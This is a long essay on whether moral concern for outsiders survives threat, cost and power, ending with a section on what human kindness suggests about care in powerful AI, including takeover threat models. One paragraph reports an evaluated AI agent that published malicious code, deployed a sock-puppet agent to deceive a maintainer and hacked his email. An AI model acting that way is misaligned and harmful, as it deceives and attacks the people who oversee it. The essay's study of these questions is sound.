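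"Amplify" is also the wrong word for some of the evidence. Schulz and colleagues found differences in trust among people whose ancestors had lived under different marriage rules. If the rules caused those differences, they changed what later generations felt. Other institutions work by strengthening the excluded people, who don't need wider sympathies to object to their own mistreatment. Luco describes research by Beth Simmons which found that, in countries moving from autocracy towards democracy, ratifying the international convention against torture was associated with almost a 40 percent increase in the likelihood of improving by one category on a scale of torture. Simmons thinks this is because a treaty gives citizens a right they can demand and courts in which to demand it.

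The defender's reply is strongest for those who can't demand anything, such as animals and people not yet born, because someone else has to care about them first. Even then, how many people care may matter less than the rules they act under. In Hauser's experiment, one greedy member of a group of five could ruin the outcome for the next generation when everyone chose separately, but a vote prevented this. If three of the five had been greedy, the same vote would have required the other two to take 20 units as well.

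## Whether extended concern survives threat, cost and unequal power

The people in Hauser's experiment were safe, the sums were small and nobody could harm anyone else. Concern for strangers and animals has become law mostly in countries where people also have enough to eat and don't expect an invasion. The harder cases are people who have lost that security, or who stand to gain by ignoring a being that can't retaliate.

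### A morality that responds to danger

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), offer the fullest theory of how threat affects the moral circle. They begin with four features of modern morality that they think selection for cooperation can't explain. Many people now believe that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself, and that race, sex and religion are not grounds for giving someone lower standing. They also believe that every human being has rights against any government, and that people who can neither help nor threaten them, such as those with severe disabilities, matter morally.

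If morality evolved because it helped groups cooperate and compete, it is puzzling that people extend moral concern to animals and outsiders. Early humans relied on killing animals for meat and skins, so a band that spared them would have gone without. A band that dealt fairly with outsiders who didn't do the same would have been easy to exploit. Buchanan and Powell call this inclusive morality an anomaly, but they don't think it goes against human nature. They argue that people inherit a capacity for both inclusive morality and exclusive morality, which limits moral standing to one's own group, and that how dangerous the surroundings seem largely determines which one develops.

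Buchanan and Powell compare exclusive morality to the armour of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it only when predators are about works better than always growing it. Biologists call this adaptive plasticity, an evolved capacity to develop differently according to cues in the environment. Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusive morality also develops in response to cues, in this case ones that once reliably signalled danger from outsiders, such as raids, competition for scarce food and unfamiliar diseases. Hostility has drawbacks too, because people who shun their neighbours lose trade, allies and possible spouses. The two philosophers add that the response may be more like a dial than a switch, since moralities can be more or less inclusive.

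Such a mechanism could evolve only if our ancestors sometimes gained by treating outsiders well. Signs of long-distance trade go far back in prehistory, and hunter-gatherers commonly marry into other groups and form alliances with them. Buchanan and Powell still think contact with outsiders was usually dangerous, partly because of evidence from apes. Chimpanzees, whose food is scattered, often raid and kill their neighbours. Bonobos have plentiful food and are fairly peaceful. Humans are equally closely related to both, but bonobos have the small teeth and short faces that domestic animals tend to acquire, which suggests that they became peaceful later and that the common ancestor lived more like a chimpanzee.

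They also consider a different history, in which the earliest humans lived in such isolated families that anyone they met was probably a relative. Helping everybody would have worked well, as it does at first for the herring gull, and people would have learned to discriminate only when groups began to meet. Under either history, people are able both to help everybody and to discriminate.

### Inclusive morality as a luxury

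If exclusive morality protects people from threats, we would expect them to give it up only where they feel safe. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", one likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. These include physical security, enough wealth that sharing isn't dangerous, low rates of infectious disease, and institutions such as markets that let strangers deal peacefully. Such conditions don't guarantee a wide moral circle, because people also need new norms, arguments and ways of taking another's perspective, and old customs can outlast the dangers that produced them. One of their examples is the honour culture of the American South, which may descend from herders who had to deter thieves without help from police.

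A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found "luxury good" a strange term for this idea, and it can mislead. Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. The survey of 60 countries described earlier found that people in richer countries were slightly *less* impartial between those close to them and strangers, so impartiality is not a luxury in the economist's sense, though the claim about fragility could still be true.

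The historical evidence for the theory is that large-scale abolition and animal protection began in countries that were getting rich. But many far poorer societies have also protected animals. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka restricted the slaughter of animals and provided medical care for them. Buchanan and Powell reply that vegetarians in Asian religions may have been trying to escape the cycle of rebirth, and may not have thought that animals mattered for their own sake. That explanation fits some of them, but it fits less well with the *Acaranga Sutra*, an early Jain scripture in which one reason given against killing is that all beings are fond of life and hate pain.

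### How a circle shrinks

The theory also covers regression, the loss of inclusive morality after a society has acquired it. Because people respond to the danger they perceive, a false belief in danger is enough to cause regression. Buchanan and Powell argue that people form such beliefs easily because, for ancestral humans, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while shunning a harmless one meant a missed opportunity.

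To see how far this tilts the judgement, suppose that a missed opportunity costs 1 unit and an attack costs 100. If p is the chance that the stranger is dangerous, it pays to keep away whenever

100p > 1 − p

which is true for any p above about 1 percent. Where two strangers in a hundred are dangerous, people who follow this rule will shun all hundred, and they will be wrong about 98 of them. The numbers are invented, but with any similar difference in cost, selection would favour people who see enemies where there are none.

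Two habits of thought make the error worse. Young children tend to assume that members of a group share a hidden essence that fixes how they behave. People also generalise more readily from one member's violence to the whole group than from one member's kindness. A leader can exploit both habits to make a population hate a minority, first by teaching people to see the minority as a distinct kind and then by linking it to disease, crime or parasitism. Nazi propagandists described Jews as a bacillus, and those who incited the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches.

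Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told German schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Its writers evidently thought that the ordinary version might interfere with their aims. Eugenicists in several countries used the same methods against fellow citizens, whom they described as carriers of hereditary disease and as idlers who would consume the nation's wealth. A false alarm can also create a real threat to both sides, because a group that arms itself against an imaginary enemy gives the other group a reason to arm.

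Buchanan and Powell argue that dehumanising language is indirect evidence of inclusive morality, because nobody would need to portray victims as vermin unless most people thought that people deserve consideration simply because they are human. This is partly convincing, but many of the victims were neighbours and colleagues. People would have felt ordinary sympathy for them without any belief in universal rights, and propagandists would have had to overcome that sympathy too.

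### What the critics say the theory gives away

The theory is meant to answer conservatives who think that evolved psychology limits the moral circle. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that the theory proves these conservatives right "where it matters most". Places that suffer from poverty and ethnic violence most need a wider circle, but the theory implies that the circle can't widen there. Sauer prefers to rely on institutions that make people cooperate regardless of how they feel, and on redirecting emotions such as disgust, which he thinks do more than a lack of empathy to keep groups oppressed.

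Sauer's objection can be partly answered. A government can vaccinate people or suppress banditry out of self-interest, and so remove the cues of danger before anyone's sympathies have widened. The theory may therefore still be workable as a policy. But the objection seems decisive about robustness. If wide concern needs safety, then it doesn't survive threat, however good the prospects are for making the world safer.

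Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, argue that when danger disappears, people lose a reason for hostility but don't gain a reason to care. People who no longer fear a neighbouring tribe may start trading with it out of self-interest and remain indifferent to members who have nothing to sell. Trade would never extend concern to pigs or people not yet born. Buchanan and Powell admit that safety doesn't automatically produce deep concern for outsiders. But they also describe altruism and exclusion as two sides of one adaptive coin, which Persson and Savulescu argue would make inclusive morality impossible. Persson and Savulescu think instead that altruism needed conflict to evolve but doesn't need it to persist, and that it can spread to outsiders through cooperation, imagination and reasoning. Kidney donation to strangers suggests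 they are right at least that altruism can extend to outsiders, since the donors aren't trading for anything.

They also point out a flaw in the comparison with water fleas, which keep their armour permanently once they have grown it, even in safe water. Human hostility can lie dormant for decades and then return, so it is more like a reflex than armour. This correction improves the theory but makes its conclusion gloomier, because it implies that people who grew up in safety also have the reflex.

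Persson and Savulescu had argued earlier, in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017), that threat explains only part of human partiality. Parents favour their own children even in the safest countries. Nepotism flourishes in courts and palaces because top positions stay scarce however rich a society becomes. We also care less about the distant future than about next week, though future people pose no threat to anyone. If concern falls with distance even in the best conditions, making people safer will reduce their hostility but do little to change how quickly their concern falls off.

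Other critics doubt the picture of prehistory. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, thinks that the usual account of the origins of morality is gender-biased, and that Buchanan and Powell assume more innate structure than they need. Sterelny, in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?*, agrees with Buchanan and Powell that moral thinking is highly plastic but gives it a different evolutionary basis. In *The Pleistocene Social Contract* (2021), he traces human cooperation mainly to the rewards of foraging together, and argues that for most of prehistory neighbouring bands had more to gain from good relations than from war. Archaeologists still disagree about how violent the period was. If Sterelny is right, people have long dealt flexibly with outsiders as an ordinary part of life. Concern for strangers would then be less fragile than the luxury theory implies, but it would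 also be weaker evidence that social instincts generalize.

### What threat does to concern

Much of the evidence that Buchanan and Powell cite is correlational. Ethnocentric attitudes are more common in countries with more infectious disease, xenophobia tends to rise in severe economic downturns, and epidemics have often led to harsh treatment of immigrants. Countries with a lot of disease also tend to be poor and badly governed, so the first correlation can't isolate the effect of disease. Imagined threats count as much as real ones in their account, so a fair test has to identify the threat independently of the hatred it is meant to explain. Otherwise, any outbreak of hatred could be explained by saying that people must have felt threatened.

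Chance events have provided some tests of this kind. In October 2002, the European Social Survey was conducting interviews when terrorists killed 202 people in Bali. The sociologist Joscha Legewie compared people interviewed before and after the attack in nine countries. Attitudes to immigrants became more hostile in some countries and did not detectably change in others. In 2015, hundreds of thousands of refugees landed on the Greek islands nearest to Turkey, while similar islands slightly further away received few. Most of the refugees moved on within days, but Dominik Hangartner and colleagues found more hostility on the exposed islands, including towards immigrants and Muslims who had nothing to do with the landings. These studies are better designed than comparisons between countries, and they support the view that sudden strain narrows concern, though not everywhere.

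Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016) and found that people exposed to wartime violence tend to cooperate more afterwards, at least within their own communities. Where researchers compared behaviour towards insiders and outsiders, people became more cooperative mainly towards insiders. Exposure to war can therefore strengthen concern for people near the centre of the moral circle without strengthening it for those at the edge.

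The effect of a threat on concern for outsiders also depends on where the threat comes from. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, European Union countries gave temporary protection to more than four million Ukrainians. Some of the most welcoming, such as Poland, had refused to take in Syrians a few years earlier. Fear of Russia probably made Ukrainians seem closer. Something similar may have happened in Britain, where fear of revolution stalled the campaign against the slave trade but war with France later helped it. Parliament passed the full ban during the Napoleonic Wars, which is evidence against explaining abolition as a product of security.

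Democracies have also excluded people in wartime and readmitted them later. In 1942 the United States began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded $20,000 to each survivor. The norm of equal citizenship gave way when people were frightened, which was when it was most needed, but it survived, and people later condemned the internment by appealing to it. Hardship doesn't always prevent expansion. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, when Britain was still rationing food. Perhaps the memory of exclusion can partly substitute for the comfort that the theory says encourages expansion.

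A minority keep their concern under the worst threats. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised more than 28,000 people who risked their lives to save Jews. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed about 400 rescuers for *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) and found that around two-thirds had first helped because someone asked them to, which suggests that others might have helped if asked. Even if the true number of rescuers was many times the number recognised, they were a tiny fraction of the population of occupied Europe.

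### Animals that people care about and eat

Threat is rare in rich countries, but concern for others constantly requires small sacrifices, and meat is the clearest case. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that people kill more than 80 billion land animals for meat each year, about nine in ten of them chickens. That is roughly ten times the number in the early 1960s, while the human population has grown less than threefold. Alison Mood and colleagues estimate that farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

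In a 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84 percent of EU citizens said their country should protect the welfare of farmed animals better than it does now. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 percent of Americans said animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. Few of those Americans can have been vegetarians, since only about 5 percent of Americans say they are.

The law has a similar gap. The EU's governing treaty requires member states to give "full regard" to the welfare of animals as sentient beings, but Persson and Savulescu remark that nobody could seriously claim that breeding and killing billions of them fits that principle. Most US states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a farmer may legally treat a pig in ways that would be criminal if done to a dog. Buchanan and Powell cite America's Humane Slaughter Act as a sign of moral change,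 but the government doesn't apply it to poultry, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals Americans eat.

Buchanan and Powell reply that farming doesn't refute the trend towards concern for animals, just as surviving dictatorships don't refute the spread of civil rights. Persson and Savulescu answer that this confuses how widely a norm has been accepted with how well people follow it once they accept it. Dictatorships haven't accepted civil rights, but the farming takes place in countries that have declared animals sentient.

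People may care about farmed animals but care about other things more. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more a dozen and a hen lays 25 dozen a year. Keeping one hen out of a cage for a year then costs shoppers an extra $25. Someone who buys the cheaper eggs has shown that they value the hen's cage-free year at less than $25, but they may still value it at $10. On this view, concern for animals has generalized but is outweighed, as people's concern for their own health is when they order dessert.

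But the same shopper may pay $1,000 for an operation on a dog. If hens and dogs can suffer to a similar degree, the shopper must be giving the hen's suffering far less weight, which is itself a failure to generalize. People seem to give an animal even less weight when it is used for food. Boyka Bratanova, Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian told Australian students about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Students who learned that local people ate it thought it less capable of suffering, and less deserving of concern, than students who weren't told this. None of them was ever going to eat one, so they can't have been excusing their own behavior. People who do eat the animal also have a motive to ignore its suffering, which would presumably add to the effect.

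People often support more protection for animals when they vote than when they shop. In 2018 about 63 percent of Californian voters approved a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures, though many of them must have been buying such food every week. As with Hauser's pool, a vote spares people the worry that they will pay more while everyone else carries on as before. The EU has banned the barest battery cages since 2012. Both reforms are real gains for the animals, and consumers pay for them, but the cost is small. In 2022 about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to abolish factory farming over 25 years. The European Commission promised in 2021 that by 2023 it would propose an end to caged farming, but it missed that deadline.

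### Foreign aid and the order of love

Foreign aid tests extended concern at an even lower cost per person. Since 1970, rich countries have had a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income, but in 2024 only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it. According to the OECD, its main donor countries together gave $212 billion that year, or 0.33 percent of their income. The United States gave 0.22 percent.

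Governments then cut aid sharply. In March 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced the cancellation of 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, the country's aid agency. Britain had said in February that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 and spend the money on defence, a direct case of threat displacing concern. In June the OECD projected that total aid would fall by 9 to 17 percent in 2025, after a fall the year before. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the American cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. That figure comes from a model and depends on how much of the lost funding other donors and governments replace, but the harm would be large even if the true number were much lower.

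The cuts coincided with a public argument about whether people should care about everyone equally. In January 2025 the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, defended his government's immigration policy by saying that one loves one's family first, then neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and then the rest of the world. He told critics to look up *ordo amoris*, the order of love, a phrase from Augustine. Others soon applied the idea to aid.

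There is a serious case for favoring people close to us. Augustine thought that we should love everyone equally but, because we can't help everyone, should help those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to us, as if by lot. Thomas Aquinas went further and held that closer ties create stronger claims. A mother usually knows what her child needs far better than a distant benefactor would, and if everyone were equally responsible for every child, no one in particular would be accountable for any of them. A government also has reason to favor its own citizens, because it spends money that it has compelled them to pay. Partial love may also be good in itself. *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Brownstein and Kelly's (2019) review of Buchanan and Powell's book, cites a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 nations in which strong social relationships were "virtually necessary"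 for high happiness. Brownstein and Kelly suspect that the large institutions that spread inclusive values have also weakened families and communities, and they regard that as a moral loss.

On this view, morality may require much more concern for those close to us than for distant others, and equal concern for everyone would be a fault. Sterelny similarly objects that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against people who think obligations arise from relationships.

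Pope Francis rejected Vance's version in a February 2025 letter to the American bishops. He wrote that "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests" and pointed them to the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger from a hostile people. Vance's defenders could answer that the Samaritan helped a man he came across on the road and didn't go looking for others to help.

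That is a fair reading of the parable, but it doesn't justify the cuts. An order of love determines who comes first, and a country that spends 22 cents in every $100 on foreigners already puts its own citizens first. Aquinas himself accepted that one should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent. A patient who will die without HIV drugs seems to be in such need. Supporters of the cuts therefore need another argument, such as that the aid was wasteful or that poor countries should pay for their own clinics, and many made such arguments.

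Voters may also have misjudged the cost. In an early 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took up 26 percent of the federal budget, when the true figure is about 1 percent. After they were told this, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58 to 34 percent. Overestimating the cost of helping others can evidently narrow concern for them, much as imagining a threat can.

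### Those who cannot retaliate or repay

Reciprocity gives people a reason to treat others well when those others can return a favour or an injury. To find out whether people remain concerned for others without that reason, we have to look at how they treat those in their power. This evidence also matters for any argument from human kindness to the conduct of a powerful AI system.

Some apparent kindness to the weak may be prudence. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that a more cosmopolitan morality now serves the interests of the rich, because modern technology gives the poor new means of violent retaliation. Buchanan and Powell doubt this, arguing that global inequality mostly harms the worst-off and that exploited people can seldom make their exploiters' lives unpleasant enough to force change. They see spending on disabled people as better evidence of concern without a strategic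 motive. It is good evidence, but self-interest could still play a part, since disabled people have relatives who vote and any taxpayer may become disabled.

Economic games remove most of these complications. When the recipient can veto an offer, as in the ultimatum game, people offer about 40 percent of the money on average, according to a review by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues. When the recipient is powerless, as in the dictator game, the average is 28 percent and about a third of people give nothing, according to Christoph Engel's review of more than 600 experimental conditions. So most of the generosity survives the loss of the veto. But when Todd Cherry and colleagues had American students earn the money first and hid who gave what even from the experimenters, about 95 percent of the students kept it all. The experiment suggests that ordinary generosity depends heavily on unearned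 money and the possibility of being seen, though a few dollars in a laboratory are a poor guide to how people treat someone in visible distress.

Parents have almost complete power over their infants, and most use it to feed, protect and comfort them, even when they lose sleep doing so. Kin selection explains much of this care. Adoptive parents are a better test of whether it extends beyond kin. In a study of about 13,000 American households, Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell found that adoptive parents spent at least as much time and money on their children as biological parents did. But adoptive parents are an unusual group, because they wanted a child enough to meet an adoption agency's requirements. Love also doesn't prevent all abuse of power. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about six in ten children under five regularly suffer physical punishment or psychological aggression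 at home.

Pet owners extend this sort of care to another species. Nearly all American owners told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that their pets were part of the family. Even unwanted animals do better than they used to. The ASPCA, an animal welfare charity, estimates that American shelters killed about 2.6 million a year in 2011 and about 920,000 by the end of the decade. A cat can repay its owner only with company and can't retaliate, but the owner chose the cat, lives with it and can give it up. The treatment of rabbits shows how much this relationship matters. People keep rabbits as pets, test chemicals on them and eat them. The rabbits are equally helpless in all three cases, but usually only the pet owners care much about how they feel.

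Rulers have power over people they didn't choose and will mostly never meet, and their record is much worse. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Two to three million people died in Bengal in 1943 under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. China, with no elections and no free press, lost tens of millions of people to famine between 1959 and 1961. Sen's explanation is that famines don't kill rulers, but rulers work to prevent them when hungry people can vote and newspapers can embarrass the government. Ashoka publicly regretted the slaughter in his conquest of Kalinga and turned to the welfare of his subjects, but few conquerors have done the same. For the most part, subjects became safer as they gained some power over their rulers.

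People commonly care for those who can't retaliate, but mainly when they live with a few dependants and have taken them on as their own. Such care is uncommon when the powerful deal with large numbers at a distance, and rarer still when they profit from those in their power. Farmed animals are in the worst position on numbers, distance and profit.

Of the three pressures, extended concern has survived threat best, when judged over decades. Frightened societies have quickly excluded people and sometimes killed them, but several later restored the standing of those they had excluded and were ashamed of what they had done. Concern has survived cost mainly when the cost was low or a law spread it over everyone. There is least evidence that concern restrains those who profit from great power over strangers. The powerless who were treated best have usually had an owner who loved them, a relative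 who could vote, or a newspaper on their side.

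## What the human record can show about care in AI systems

If companies build AI systems far more capable than people, those systems may come to have as much power over us as we have over hens and rabbits. Some AI researchers look to human kindness for hints about how such a system would treat us. A few expect a powerful AI would care about people at least slightly, even if nobody worked out how to make it care. Others claim only that engineers could learn to build a caring AI by finding out why people care. Human kindness is much better evidence for the second claim than for the first.

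### Care for everything that can feel

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that companies should aim for an AI that robustly cares about sentient life, meaning every being that can feel (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He thinks this may be easier to build than an AI that cares about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient too. His evidence is that people have some empathy for animals. He suspects this empathy arises because the brain, for efficiency, models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. An AI that modelled others in the same way might also come to feel for them.

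The argument assumes that the AI will be sentient, which nobody knows how to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute address this assumption in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would necessarily be conscious, and they add that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want a universe full of flourishing minds. They say they would welcome strange new minds and care about their welfare, but they think most possible minds wouldn't do the same for us.

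Soares had earlier questioned whether an AI would reuse its self-model to understand others, as people do. This shortcut works for humans because their brains are alike, so whatever represents my pain is already in the right format to represent yours. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might have a dozen separate parts that together play the role pain plays in us. Its self-model would then be a poor starting point for modelling a person. One can reply that today's leading systems first learn by predicting vast amounts of human writing, so they get a lot of practice at modelling people and may well use the same machinery to model themselves.

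Even so, modelling someone's feelings isn't the same as caring about them. The football fans described earlier could all see that a man was in pain, but whether they helped him depended partly on his team. In Byrnes's model, too, recognizing a feeling and caring about it are separate steps. An effective torturer needs an accurate model of what hurts. Shared circuits may explain how people know that a dog is suffering without explaining why they care.

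The human record also gives little support to the idea that caring for all sentient life is easier than caring for one's own kind. People and hens are both sentient, but that has done very little to improve how people treat hens. Sutskever acknowledged that human empathy for animals may not be big enough. We would have good reason to fear an AI that felt about us as we feel about other sentient species.

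Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, raised a different problem, which is that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions of them. If an AI gave every sentient being equal weight, eight billion people would make up about 0.8 percent of the beings it cared about if there were a trillion sentient AIs, and about 0.0008 percent if there were a quadrillion. Someone who accepts equal weight for equal interests should perhaps accept this too, if the AIs can feel. But anyone who wants humans to stay in control needs an AI that is partial to humans, with something like Augustine's order of love that places people near the centre.

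Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He still wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider, and he hoped someone would find a way to cap the power of the strongest systems. He warned that if a powerful enough system cared for sentient life very single-mindedly, "we might not like the results".

Later in the interview, Sutskever called it mysterious that evolution could give people social desires at all. Genes can connect a reward to the smell of food because the body has a sensor for smell, but it has none for good standing with one's neighbours. He had wondered whether genes point to a fixed place in the brain, but rejected this because some people lose half their brain in childhood and all the usual regions then develop in the remaining half. Byrnes's crude detectors and learned predictors are one attempt at a solution. Sutskever,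 however, knew of no hypothesis he found satisfying, so he was hoping that AI would share the results of a mechanism he couldn't yet explain.

### People as a working example

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI safety researchers, argued in 2022 that their field should look for the mechanism that leads people to care about things in the world. Researchers had spent years asking how an idealised AI could come to care about objects such as diamonds, but there may be no workable way to make such an AI care about anything. Some people do care about diamonds, and many more care about dogs, so an explanation of how people come to care must exist. Humans are also the only generally intelligent minds anyone has been able to study, and some of them care about creatures much weaker than themselves.

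Turner illustrates the point by imagining an alien whose species solved the problem of making minds care but has forgotten how. The alien leaves behind a few billion of the minds it trained. Any sensible researcher would put other work aside to study them, and Turner argues that we already have such minds in humans.

The two don't argue that AI will be kind because people are. Pope offers flight as a comparison, since no bird can lift a ton but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that can. He thinks that until we know exactly why some people care about animals, we can't say whether a similar process could make an AI care about people. That uncertainty is a good reason both to study people and to avoid predicting AI behavior from theirs.

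Critics replied that human kindness may depend on people having roughly similar power. Someone who had always been able to end any conflict by destroying the other side, they argued, would probably not be very kind. Defenders objected that this was an argument from analogy that offered no mechanism, and cited parents and animal rights activists as people who care about those with much less power. One critic then suggested a mechanism. A healthy, strong person has a reason to support norms that protect the weak, because she may fall ill and need that protection. Once established, these norms also protect people who were never strong. An AI that never expects to be weak would lack this reason to support them.

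Pope was also encouraged by how much people differ in how caring they are. He measured selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking the most caring person in a thousand takes about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is very little selection, yet the person picked is far more caring than the median person. Pope reasoned that people would hardly differ if the human mechanism were already close to its limit, so there must be room to scale it up.

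The conclusion doesn't follow, because things can vary widely below a ceiling. Exam marks may run from 30 to 98 when nobody can score more than 100. Selecting harder also brings diminishing returns if caring follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits many human traits. The one-in-a-thousand person is then about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. Another ten bits of selection finds the one-in-a-million person, at about 4.8, and ten more finds the one-in-a-billion person, at 6.0.

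The selector also has to measure caring, and can probably do so only roughly. Suppose scores on a kindness test correlate at 0.5 with how people behave when it really matters. The best scorer among a thousand people would then, on average, be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in real kindness. About one person in 20 is at least that kind, so more than half of the ten bits of selection would have gone toward finding someone who does well on the test.

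Pope could answer that he wants to understand the mechanism, and that engineers who understood it could do far more than pick the best existing specimen. Breeders have pushed some traits well beyond their old range. When Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of a 1957 meat breed and a 2005 one on the same feed, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. But birds bred for fast growth often have trouble walking, so pushing one trait that far can damage others.

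Another commenter observed that engineers only have to make one AI kind, not a whole civilisation. That makes exceptional people, such as the kidney donors, more relevant to AI than to human nature in general. But nobody has tested how they would behave with unlimited power over the strangers they helped.

### Whether an AI would be slightly kind

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. In 2023 he challenged Soares and Yudkowsky, who seemed almost certain that an AI that took over would care so little about people that it would kill everyone. He thought the human record made this confidence unreasonable, though he agreed that a takeover would be a disaster and put the chance that it would kill billions of people at around 50 percent.

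Christiano defined kindness as caring about what existing weak beings want, and measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend on them. He was confident that humans would spend more than a millionth, and they surely do, since foreign aid alone came to about a five-hundredth of the world's income in 2024. But people pass this test while farming and killing animals on a vast scale. Christiano answered that people kill cows to get something they want, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. At this level of kindness, then, a weak being's survival depends largely on how much others would gain from its death.

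His main evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent type of mind we have observed, turned out to be kind. We can learn a surprising amount from a single case. Suppose we think there is a 99 percent chance that only one type of mind in a thousand is kind, and a 1 percent chance that nine in ten are. If we then pick one type at random and find that it is kind, the chance that kindness is common rises from 1 percent to about 90 percent.

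The human record is evidence about AI only if humans are something like a random sample from a population that also includes AIs. Christiano argued that our interest in kindness doesn't depend on humans happening to be kind, since any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind. That is true, but probably only a species that cooperates on a large scale can build computers. The species that ask the question will therefore tend to have social instincts, even if most possible minds don't.

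Christiano also considered the objection that human kindness is only a misfire of instincts to care for kin or babies. He replied that AI training could misfire in a similar way, because developers reward AI systems for doing what people like. Soares had argued that kindness helped our ancestors largely by winning them allies, and that it was only one way to do so. A mind could win allies just as well through a record of keeping its word, or by letting others inspect its reasoning, without caring about anybody.

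One argument against his own view impressed Christiano. Evolution shaped human feelings before our ancestors were very clever, and it hasn't had time to remove our kindness since. But developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano accepted that if kindness often lowers the AI's score, enough training will eventually remove it.

In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) has since described a case in which training to succeed at tasks evidently hadn't produced much consideration for people. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude published malicious code to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and it also hacked the maintainer's email. One incident doesn't show what an AI would do with resources to spare, but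 the maintainer was an obstacle, and slight kindness protects people least when they are in the way.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI would be kind because human kindness had so many causes. People needed to trade favours, were allied with those who lived nearby, used their own feelings to understand others, and later acquired religions that reinforced all this. An AI is unlikely to share that whole history. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the long list of causes. If ten separate causes each add a little kindness, another kind of mind will probably have ten of its own, and the unusually strong and weak ones will tend to cancel out.

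Which of them is right depends on whether the causes add up or multiply. If they add up, missing a few makes little difference. If they multiply, so that kindness needs all ten, an AI with an independent 50 percent chance of having each has about one chance in a thousand of being kind. Byrnes's circuit works partly by multiplication, since it gives no reward or punishment without arousal. But no one knows how the corresponding causes would combine in an AI, so the number of causes is weak evidence for either side.

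### Caring in the wrong way

Soares's deeper objection was that "caring about what weak beings want" can mean many things, most of them bad for us. For example, it is unclear whether an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be more inclined to teach the aliens about friendship than to give them what they wanted.

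Christiano replied that ordinary people who are trying to help someone notice when that person hates the help, and try something else. He argued that an AI would only have to be that sensible to discover that people don't want it to murder them. Soares was thinking of a subtler failure, in which people agree to each of a long series of changes and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange changed Soares's view slightly, and he came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep existing people alive and alter them to suit itself.

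Human history contains both kinds of help. An owner who nurses an old dog is helping it in Christiano's sense, while pug breeders altered dogs to suit themselves. The second kind sometimes happens even to people who can object. For more than a century, Canada's government and churches took Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools, where staff punished many of them for speaking their own languages. Many of those responsible believed they were helping. The schools continued even though parents protested and hid their children.

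Yudkowsky and Soares developed this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025). They suspect that picking up new concerns from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. They argue that even if an AI did pick up a slight preference for free people getting what they want, its other preferences would distort it. People who love wild nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some way too. It might grant everyone's wishes, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

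They offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions. The examples show that slight care could go wrong in many ways, but we can't estimate how likely those outcomes are by counting them. An AI that has learned from human writing will know that people who ask for freedom don't mean "grant any wish", but getting it to act on that knowledge is harder. *If Anyone Builds It* warns against assuming that an AI which behaves nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice, because it may behave nicely for reasons other than niceness while it has few alternatives.

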